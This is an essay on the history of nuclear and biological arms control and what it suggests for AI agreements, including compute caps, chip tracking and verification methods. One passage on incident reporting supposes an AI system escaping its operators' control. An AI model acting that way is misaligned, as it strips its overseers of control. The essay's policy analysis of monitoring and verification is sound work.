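The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check compliance with a ban on all nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion in the air leaves radioactive dust that aircraft can collect far away, which is how the United States discovered the Soviet test of 1949. A small explosion underground is much harder to tell from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet territory, and by early 1963 they had reduced their demand to seven visits a year. Khrushchev, who suspected that the inspectors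 would be spies, offered two or three.

In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain left underground tests out of their negotiations and agreed in ten days to ban all other nuclear tests. They could check such a ban from outside one another's territory. That October the United States launched the first of its Vela satellites, which monitored space, and later the atmosphere, for nuclear explosions.

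Testing moved underground. To win over the Senate, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The treaty is still in force, partly because it hardly slowed the development of new weapons and required no signatory to give up anything it considered vital. It greatly reduced fallout, which makes it a clear success as a public health measure, but it did not end the arms race, as some had hoped.

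### Missiles and missile defences, 1972

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements on nuclear forces in Moscow on May 26, 1972. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and the two countries reduced this to one site each in 1974. The treaty was meant to leave both countries' cities open to attack, because neither side would have much reason to strike first if it couldn't stop a retaliatory strike.

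SALT I, a five-year interim agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States had 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, finished or under construction. The Soviet Union also got a higher limit for submarines. The Americans accepted lower limits because they had more bombers, which SALT I did not cover, and more advanced missiles.

Both governments had reasons to limit missile defences. Soviet leaders feared American technology, and scientists had been telling them that defences invited a larger attack. The US Senate had approved an American system in 1969 by a single vote, so Nixon was trading away something Congress might have stopped anyway. *The Purposes of Arms Control* uses the treaty as an example of how one agreement can serve disarmament, stability and the search for advantage at once.

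The two sides relied on satellites and other national means of observation, and promised not to interfere with each other's. These were good enough to catch a large violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

SALT I did not stop either side from putting several warheads on one missile, which increases the reward for striking first. The United States had begun testing such missiles in 1968 and deployed the first in 1970, while the Soviet Union did not test one until 1973. In April 1970 the Americans proposed to ban both testing and deployment, but they demanded inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow was bound to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. That would have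 let the Soviets catch up, and nobody could have checked the production ban by satellite.

A ban on testing missiles with several warheads would have been fairly easy to monitor, because radars and ships could watch the warheads come down. But it made sense only before the tests were complete, because afterwards satellite photographs of a silo could not show whether the missile inside carried one warhead or ten. While the tests were still under way, the United States was ahead and its military wanted the weapon. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

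The United States put missiles with three warheads into 550 of its existing silos, which added 1,100 warheads but no launchers. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 very large missiles with up to ten warheads each, or up to 3,080 in all. American officials worried that the Soviet Union could aim two of these warheads at each of the 1,000 silos that housed most of America's land-based missiles and still have more than 1,000 left. Soviet planners had similar worries about new American warheads.

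SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Carter signed in 1979, limited how many missiles could carry several warheads. The Senate never approved it, largely because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both countries still mostly kept to its terms until 1986. The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, but it never took effect. Russia renounced it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

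The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty because of concerns about North Korea and Iran, which were not parties to it. Putin later presented the withdrawal as the reason for new Russian weapons designed to evade missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

### Biological weapons, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention has the widest scope of these agreements and the weakest means of checking compliance. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

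President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and worried that they could give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a vast scale. Nuclear weapons also already deterred an attack. Since the United States was going to disarm whatever others did, it gave up little by accepting a treaty it could not verify.

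The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s it built a network called Biopreparat, which made medicines and vaccines as a cover. The programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat leader who moved to the United States that year, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

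Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that visits would probably miss a hidden programme while exposing commercial secrets and its own defences against biological weapons.

Scharre and Lamberth still rate the convention as generally successful. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* likewise argues that such agreements matter even when states break them. Only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and a scientist who worked on such weapons could not admit it to colleagues. The ban probably discouraged many countries that had only a mild interest in them, but it did nothing to protect the United States from its main rival. No one can be sure how many programmes exist now, because some may be secret.

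### From the INF Treaty to New START

The late Cold War agreements relied on inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other areas of arms control since World War II. Those two are the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have abandoned.

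The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had aimed new missiles of this kind at Western Europe from the 1970s, and the United States had deployed its own in response from 1983, so both sides had something to trade. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. The treaty allowed permanent inspectors outside a missile plant in each country, as well as short-notice inspections, at first 20 a year and eventually ten. All inspections ended in 2001.

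The ban did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and China was not a party to the treaty. By 2017, according to the American commander in the Pacific, the treaty would have banned about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's land-based force if China had joined. Russian leaders had complained since 2007 that the treaty restricted Russia but not China.

Russia also cheated. The United States formally accused it in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later explained that Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied the accusation. Five years of American complaints did not change its behaviour, and the United States left the treaty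 on August 2, 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested its own land-based missile with a range the treaty would have forbidden.

The START treaty of 1991 reduced the long-range nuclear forces that SALT I had only frozen. New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers at 800, including those not in use, so that neither side could keep many spares for a sudden expansion.

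New START partly solved the problem that negotiators could not solve in 1970. An inspector could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it, while a cover hid their design. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the two sides made 18 inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them in 2020.

The visits never resumed. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that arms control talks include Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States did the same in response. Russia said it would keep to the central limits, and it largely did. The US State Department concluded that Russia may have slightly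 exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale.

The United States reached that conclusion using satellites and other national means rather than inspectors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Such monitoring can apparently still reveal a large build-up, but a small excess is harder to confirm. It also becomes less reliable over time, because the two sides no longer regularly check their estimates of each other's forces.

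In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump called this a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the US government never formally replied. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and Trump said he wanted a better one. American officials wanted it to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which far outnumber those of the United States.

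### What restraint remains in late 2026

No treaty now limits the size of American or Russian nuclear forces. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, and the offer still stood in November. The United States has not made a matching promise. The old treaty's ban on interfering with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring has also lapsed.

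The United States and Russia could each expand their deployed nuclear arsenals fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Over many months, it could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarine missiles. It could at most double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles, but this would take longer. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads on land and 200 to 300 at sea. If both countries did everything possible, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

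Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, with Washington alone or with China included (Kommersant, *Рябков: оснований продолжать диалог по контролю над ядерным оружием пока нет*, 2026). China has long refused to join talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller.

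Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, proposes a simpler arrangement in which the leaders of the United States, Russia and China would each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two did. The United States had 659 and Russia 540 when they last exchanged figures, in September 2022. Lewis puts China at about 492, or 642 if it filled all its silos. None of the three would have to scrap anything, and the promise would need no inspectors because satellites can count these forces.

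This is probably the most practical idea, but the United States would have to give up more than it first appears, including an expansion that some of its officials want. The American total includes 220 submarine missiles, enough for 11 submarines with 20 each. In 2025 Congress provided money to reopen the four launch tubes that New START had required the navy to close on each submarine. Filling those tubes on 11 submarines would bring the total to 703, and also reloading 50 empty silos on land would bring it to 753.

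The proposal also shares the main weakness of SALT I, since it limits missiles but not how many warheads each one carries. Lewis acknowledges this and sees the cap as a way to gain time for talks. China has more than 600 warheads and is on course for over 1,000 by 2030, so it could keep expanding for years without reaching 700 launchers.

Several older and narrower limits are still in force: the bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed, the 1963 test ban, and the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2024, however, the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Putting that weapon in orbit would violate the ban on nuclear weapons there.

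### Why some limits lasted

| Attempt | What it limited | How states checked | What made agreement possible | Where competition went | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Their own observation | High costs; a settlement in the Pacific | Cruisers, submarines | Lapsed in 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Nothing; it proposed international ownership of nuclear plants | – | No agreement | – | Soviet bomb in 1949 |
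| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | All nuclear tests except underground | Air samples, satellites | Fear of fallout; easy checking | Underground tests | In force |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Roughly equal forces | More warheads on each missile | Later treaties replaced it |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | High costs; doubts that defences worked | Missiles and warheads | United States left in 2002 |
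| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Low military value, in American eyes | Secret Soviet programme | In force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of medium range | Inspectors until 2001; satellites | Missiles on both sides; change in Moscow | Missiles at sea, in the air and in China | Ended in 2019 |
| START to New START, 1991–2026 | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | Inspectors, shared data, satellites | End of the Cold War | Short-range and new kinds of weapons | Expired in 2026 |

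The limits that have lasted longest required their members to give up the least. Scharre and Lamberth's list includes four bans on putting weapons where nobody yet had any (Antarctica, orbit, the moon and the seabed), and all four remain in force. Five other entries capped or banned weapons that rival great powers still valued, and none is in force today: the naval treaties, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, the series from SALT I to New START, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states to destroy existing stocks under inspection, is still in force, but its members had mostly concluded that they could do without chemical weapons.

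Even a temporary agreement can be useful. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, long enough to cover some of the most dangerous periods of the rivalry.

A large technological lead made agreement much harder. In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and in 1970 only the United States had tested missiles with several warheads. In both cases the United States would not stop without strong guarantees, and the Soviet Union would not accept a freeze that left it behind. Agreement came more easily when both sides had a weapon, as with medium-range missiles in 1987, or when neither did, as with weapons in orbit. The best time to ban a new weapon is therefore before anyone has tested it, although its dangers are hardest to prove then.

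Being able to detect violations was important but did not guarantee compliance. The agreement that a great power broke on the largest scale was the only one of these that nobody could check. But the United States detected Russia's banned missile and still could not make Russia give it up. Russia no longer had much to lose if the treaty ended, because it was surrounded by countries with missiles that the treaty barred it from having.

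New rivals weakened several bilateral arms limits. Iran and North Korea gave the United States a reason to leave the ABM Treaty, and China's missiles made the INF Treaty less attractive to both parties. The test ban survived even though France and China refused to join, because their atmospheric tests gave them no military advantage that the members could not get by testing underground.

After every agreement that worked, the great powers kept competing in whatever it did not limit, so the agreement's value depended heavily on what that was. Underground nuclear tests were much less harmful than tests in the air. Extra warheads on each missile made a surprise attack much more tempting, while extra cruisers were expensive but had little such effect.

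## Agreements on military and frontier AI

Governments that want an agreement on AI first have to decide which kinds of AI it would cover. They could limit the software that helps leaders respond to a nuclear attack, drones that choose their own targets, or chatbots that help analysts write intelligence reports. They could also limit the training of the most capable general-purpose systems, known as *frontier models*. A way of checking compliance with one of these limits may be useless for another.

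### Four things an agreement could cover

**AI in nuclear command** could assess warnings, recommend responses or even launch weapons without an order. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with so few missiles, but a computer programmed to pass on every high-confidence warning would have reported it to his superiors.

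Only a few countries have nuclear command systems, and these have no civilian use. But they are among a government's most secret systems, and an inspector who understood the software might learn how to disable it. Still, a promise to keep humans in control needs less checking than most, because leaders do not want a computer to start a nuclear war without their approval. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet designers considered a fully automatic retaliation system, then built one that left the last decision to a few officers in a bunker.

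**Autonomous weapons** select and attack targets without a further human decision. Some air-defence systems have been able to do this for decades. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet after the batteries' computers misclassified the planes as missiles, killing three airmen.

A drone that needs its operator's permission to fire may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can remove the requirement. Armies have a strong reason to remove it, since an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in their "dead zone", where they consider arms control unlikely.

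**AI for intelligence and planning** is even harder to limit, because analysts use much the same chatbots as other office workers and a rival cannot see them doing it.

**Frontier training** resembles the dead-zone cases because nobody can separate the civilian version of a model from the military one. The same model can help a student with an essay or a soldier with a battle plan. But training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. A rival can find such a building even though it can't see what the chips are calculating.

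| What the agreement would cover | Can a rival recognise it from outside? | How widely do armies and economies use it? | Prospects for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | No | At very few sites, all military | Poor, but each side has its own reasons to comply |
| Autonomous weapons | Rarely | Widely, along with similar civilian drones | Poor for the weapons, better for where forces use them |
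| AI in intelligence and planning | No | Almost everywhere | Close to none |
| Frontier training | The building, but not its work | Few sites train the models, but everyone uses them | Fair for the largest sites, if engineers finish the equipment |

### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

The hardest of these to check has already caused trouble between the United States and China. Earlier in 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with the help of AI. CNN reported this on September 18, citing four anonymous sources.

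*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts, and its answer wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format this as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying evidence and called off the intercept.

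One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. That mistake did not involve AI, and it caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting.

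Still, the 2026 case is a good example of a technology creating an incident between rivals with no previous quarrel over the ship. The chatbot produced a wrong answer and a professional-looking document that made people less likely to question it.

People were involved at every stage. An analyst asked the question, officers prepared the boarding, and other officials stopped it. Requiring humans to take part in military decisions would therefore have changed nothing. The outcome depended on whether anyone checked the evidence, and AI can make such checks less likely by producing more reports than people can review.

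Suppose an office writes 100 reports a month, 2 per cent of them are badly wrong, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those. On average, one bad report gets through every five months. If AI lets the office write 1,000 reports a month with the same error rate, and the busier reviewers catch only 70 per cent of the bad ones, six get through every month, and three would still get through if the error rate were halved.

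The most useful remedy is probably for the United States to require someone to check the raw evidence before launching an operation based on a report written with AI, which would need no agreement with China. CNN found that different parts of the American military and intelligence services had their own systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking what AI produces. If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington would also have needed a quick way to explain itself to Beijing. The military crisis channels that the two countries are still negotiating could provide one.

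### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have taken three steps on AI relevant to war since 2024, and a UN conference has taken another. None of these steps limits what either country can build.

| Step | Is there a text? | What it commits governments to | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi on nuclear use, November 2024 | A sentence in each side's account of the meeting | Affirms the need for human control; not legally binding | No method agreed |
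| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Three sentences on each side's list of results | Holding talks and setting up a channel | Each side can see whether talks take place and messages arrive |
| Trump and Xi on military decisions, November 2026 | None published | By the American account, human involvement in major military actions | No method agreed |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | A decision to start drafting, but no rules yet | Two years of expert work on a text | Others can see whether a draft appears |

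Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to match it. Russia was not part of the Lima statement.

The two leaders did not define human control, so a president who has five minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would still count as being in control. The statement also leaves out AI in early-warning systems, which could give a president bad information even if the decision remains with a human. Both governments gave up very little by agreeing to the statement, and its main value may be as a starting point for rules about warning systems.

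US and Chinese officials first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with no visible result. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported another round just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then published lists of results that included an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

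The American and Chinese versions are almost identical. The American one, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contains a promise to hold the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one, published by Xinhua, has "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version uses the term AI.

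More importantly, neither side has explained which incidents it would report. Berkowitz noted this in September, and in mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A 1971 American-Soviet agreement was more specific, requiring each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

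Even with a clear definition, governments would be tempted to keep quiet, because reporting an accident exposes a weakness. The Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. An AI system that escaped its operators' control might leave no trace abroad, or might leave one that looked like a deliberate cyberattack. In the latter case, the government would have a strong reason to use the channel, since silence could make it look guilty, but its rival might not believe the explanation.

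**The November session.** According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said on November 10 that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. He also wanted the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. On November 17, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming.

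Trump and Xi discussed AI on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. As of December 5, however, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or published testing methods, reporting rules or a date for opening the channel. They may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, or officials may have met without making anything public.

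Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, the only result anyone has claimed from Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major military operation should start without a human.

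The first of these rules would ban a drone that picks its own target after losing its radio link, while the last would allow thousands of such drones as long as a general had ordered the attack. No country is known to launch major operations without a human decision anyway. Xinhua's account of the meeting reports only a general remark by Xi about human control, and no agreement on military AI. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

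The understanding currently has too little substance to do much harm or good, but it could easily turn into another pseudo-agreement like the Basic Principles of 1972.

**Autonomous weapons.** Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. The conference did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

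China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle since 2018, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban may not cover any weapon an army would want. In its papers for the talks, China defines an unacceptable weapon as one that, among other things, nobody can switch off once it has started and that kills regardless of the target.

The Geneva forum works by consensus, so any great power can block a text it dislikes. Other governments could then write a treaty without the great powers, as they did with landmines in 1997. Such a treaty might protect many civilians, but it would do little to prevent a war between the United States and China if neither joined.

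Rules on where forces use autonomous weapons look more practical than a ban on owning them. The United States and China could agree, for example, to keep armed drones in autonomous mode a certain distance from each other's crewed ships. A captain could see whether a drone had come too close but not what mode it was in, so the simplest version would keep all armed drones away. The 1972 US-Soviet naval agreement similarly banned mock attacks whatever the pilot's intent.

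### Counting chips and watching what they do

Proposals for frontier models are far more ambitious. Most would limit *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon.

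A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and supervise those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, advanced Nvidia chips from 2022, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Many models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by 2025, so the ban would stop companies from training new models as large as those.

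The two limits support each other. An H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a thousand would need about a month. Anyone cheating would therefore have to hide a fairly large cluster or wait a long time.

**Counting the chips** is the first task. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register new chips as they leave the factory, but millions are already in use, and China makes its own. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts its central estimate at 140,000 chips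 smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Satellites can find large data centres by their rows of cooling equipment and heavy power lines. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips is much harder to spot, because it uses only about 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary factory.

**Checking what the chips do** is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The owner would keep a record of the training. An inspector could later pick a few steps at random, repeat the calculations and see whether the result matched the fingerprint.

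Inspectors could check a data centre's records by repeating a small part of its work. If 5 per cent of the work differed from the records, testing 60 randomly chosen pieces would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. A sealed computer inside the host country could run the tests and report only whether the records matched, so inspectors would learn little about the model. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, but only if each side trusted the sealed computer.

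*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. If each method had only a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the methods were fully independent, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. In practice, a government might defeat several at once by hiding the whole site. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with AI agreements, but that some of the technology does not yet exist or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

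In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that customers could use to confirm where their chips were, partly by timing signals to Nvidia's servers. This could expose a careless smuggler, but a government that owns the chips can take its time opening them up and tampering with them. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to defeat security features in Intel and AMD processors. It could also make Nvidia chips appear to be running in a protected mode when they weren't.

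Political objections may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or remote shutdown functions. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" and should not have any. A chip that reports to a foreign inspector is close to what the regulator was worried about, and American officials would presumably feel the same about a Chinese one. Both governments might more readily accept monitoring equipment that they had designed together and could each take apart.

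| Task | What works | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding large data centres | Satellite photographs, power and building records | A way to find small or hidden clusters |
| Counting chips | Factory and sales records | A reliable count of chips already sold, smuggled or made in China |
| Confirming where chips are | Timing software, for honest owners | Protection against tampering by a government |
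| Confirming what chips calculate | Methods that work in research settings | Secure equipment that both rivals trust |
| Stopping chips after a breach | Designs for licences that expire | Consent from governments that fear a foreign kill switch |

Exit terms deserve more attention than they usually get. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice before a party left, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three. A country leaving an AI agreement might be able to restart idle chips in days and finish a large training run in a few months. Notice would be useful only if the country's chips stayed locked during the notice period, or if the other side could restart its own just as fast.

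One solution is to license the chips, with licences that expire unless both governments renew them. Each government could then shut down part of the other's economy, since companies also use the chips to run existing models. Another is to spread the data centres across several countries so that no government could seize a large lead. The American plan of 1946 included the same idea for nuclear plants. A simpler arrangement would leave the chips where they are and let each side keep enough to catch up if the other broke the agreement. This would reduce the fear of being cheated, but both sides would still be able to race.

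### Cheaper training and open models

A limit on compute becomes weaker as engineers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued for three years, a training run that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100s could then finish it in under three months instead of five years.

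The limits on computing power would have to fall as training became more efficient, and would eventually cover machines in universities and small companies. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Such a ban would be very difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but it is much harder to detect a few people working out a better algorithm, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research.

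The halving rate may exaggerate the danger from small clusters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the innovations separately and found that most of the gain came from changes that help much more at large scale, while small models had improved far more slowly. If so, a hidden cluster would be less dangerous than the simple calculation suggests, and cheats would still need a lot of chips.

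Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, and nobody can recall it once people have copied it. A cap that began today would therefore leave every published model in circulation, including in countries that never signed. Epoch AI, a research group, found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A cap would still slow new open-weight models, because they also start with expensive training runs.

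Fast copying also reduces the advantage of being first. If a rival can download a model nearly as good within months, both governments have less reason to fear a sudden shift in power. This weakens the case for both a race and a treaty. Relying on fast copying would be a mistake, though, because companies can keep their strongest models private, and a government might do the same.

Competition could also move from training models to running them. Recent models give better answers when they use more compute on a question, and a country with more chips can run more copies at once. A treaty that limited only training would leave this unrestricted, just as SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. Negotiators would do better to limit or monitor chips in general, but then they would be regulating a large part of the economy.

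### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The nuclear model is attractive because nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on a scarce input made in a few complicated plants. Inspectors track enriched uranium because it is easier to follow than bomb designs, and they could track chips rather than software for the same reason.

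*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* makes the most careful version of this argument. It concludes that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty could be about as difficult as problems nuclear negotiators have already handled, but that it would be much harder without that preparation. The work includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and setting up a partial verification system early that governments could expand quickly in a crisis.

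There are good reasons to doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A simple bomb needs about as much enriched uranium as it did in 1945, but the compute needed for a given AI system has been falling by around two-thirds a year. Thieves can also copy a model, which they can't do with uranium. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test from the tremors it causes, but a company can train and test a dangerous model without anyone outside noticing. Finally, most countries were willing to give up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with nuclear power. Military and civilian AI are harder to separate, because the model that could threaten a rival is often the same one that a government hopes will make its economy grow.

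Limits on AI would also come at an earlier stage than the first limits on long-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted only after both had large arsenals and knew what the weapons could do. Governments still disagree about whether AI will be decisive in war, and officials who doubt that it will be decisive will see little reason to let a rival inspect their country's data centres.

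The comparison seems fair for the largest data centres but poor for almost everything that happens after training. For finished models, biological weapons may be a closer parallel, since small groups can work with them, defence and attack require similar knowledge, and a ban without inspection leaves a great power free to cheat. That precedent is less encouraging, and it suggests combining inspection of the biggest sites with national laws against the worst uses of everything else.

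### Would a country that expects to win accept a limit?

Even perfect inspection would not help if one side preferred to race. Suppose each government values winning a race for advanced AI at 100, losing it at −100, and a disaster, such as a war or a loss of control over AI, at −300. An agreement that keeps them level is worth 0. A government that thinks it has an even chance of winning should prefer the agreement if there is any risk of disaster. One that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance expects to gain 60 if there is no disaster, so it will race unless it thinks the chance of disaster is above about 17 per cent.

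Both governments can be confident that they are ahead in AI, because each knows more about its own secret projects than about its rival's. Both would then race, even though at least one must be wrong. Sharing evidence about the dangers might change their minds more easily than sharing evidence about who is ahead, because both have strong reasons to hide their progress.

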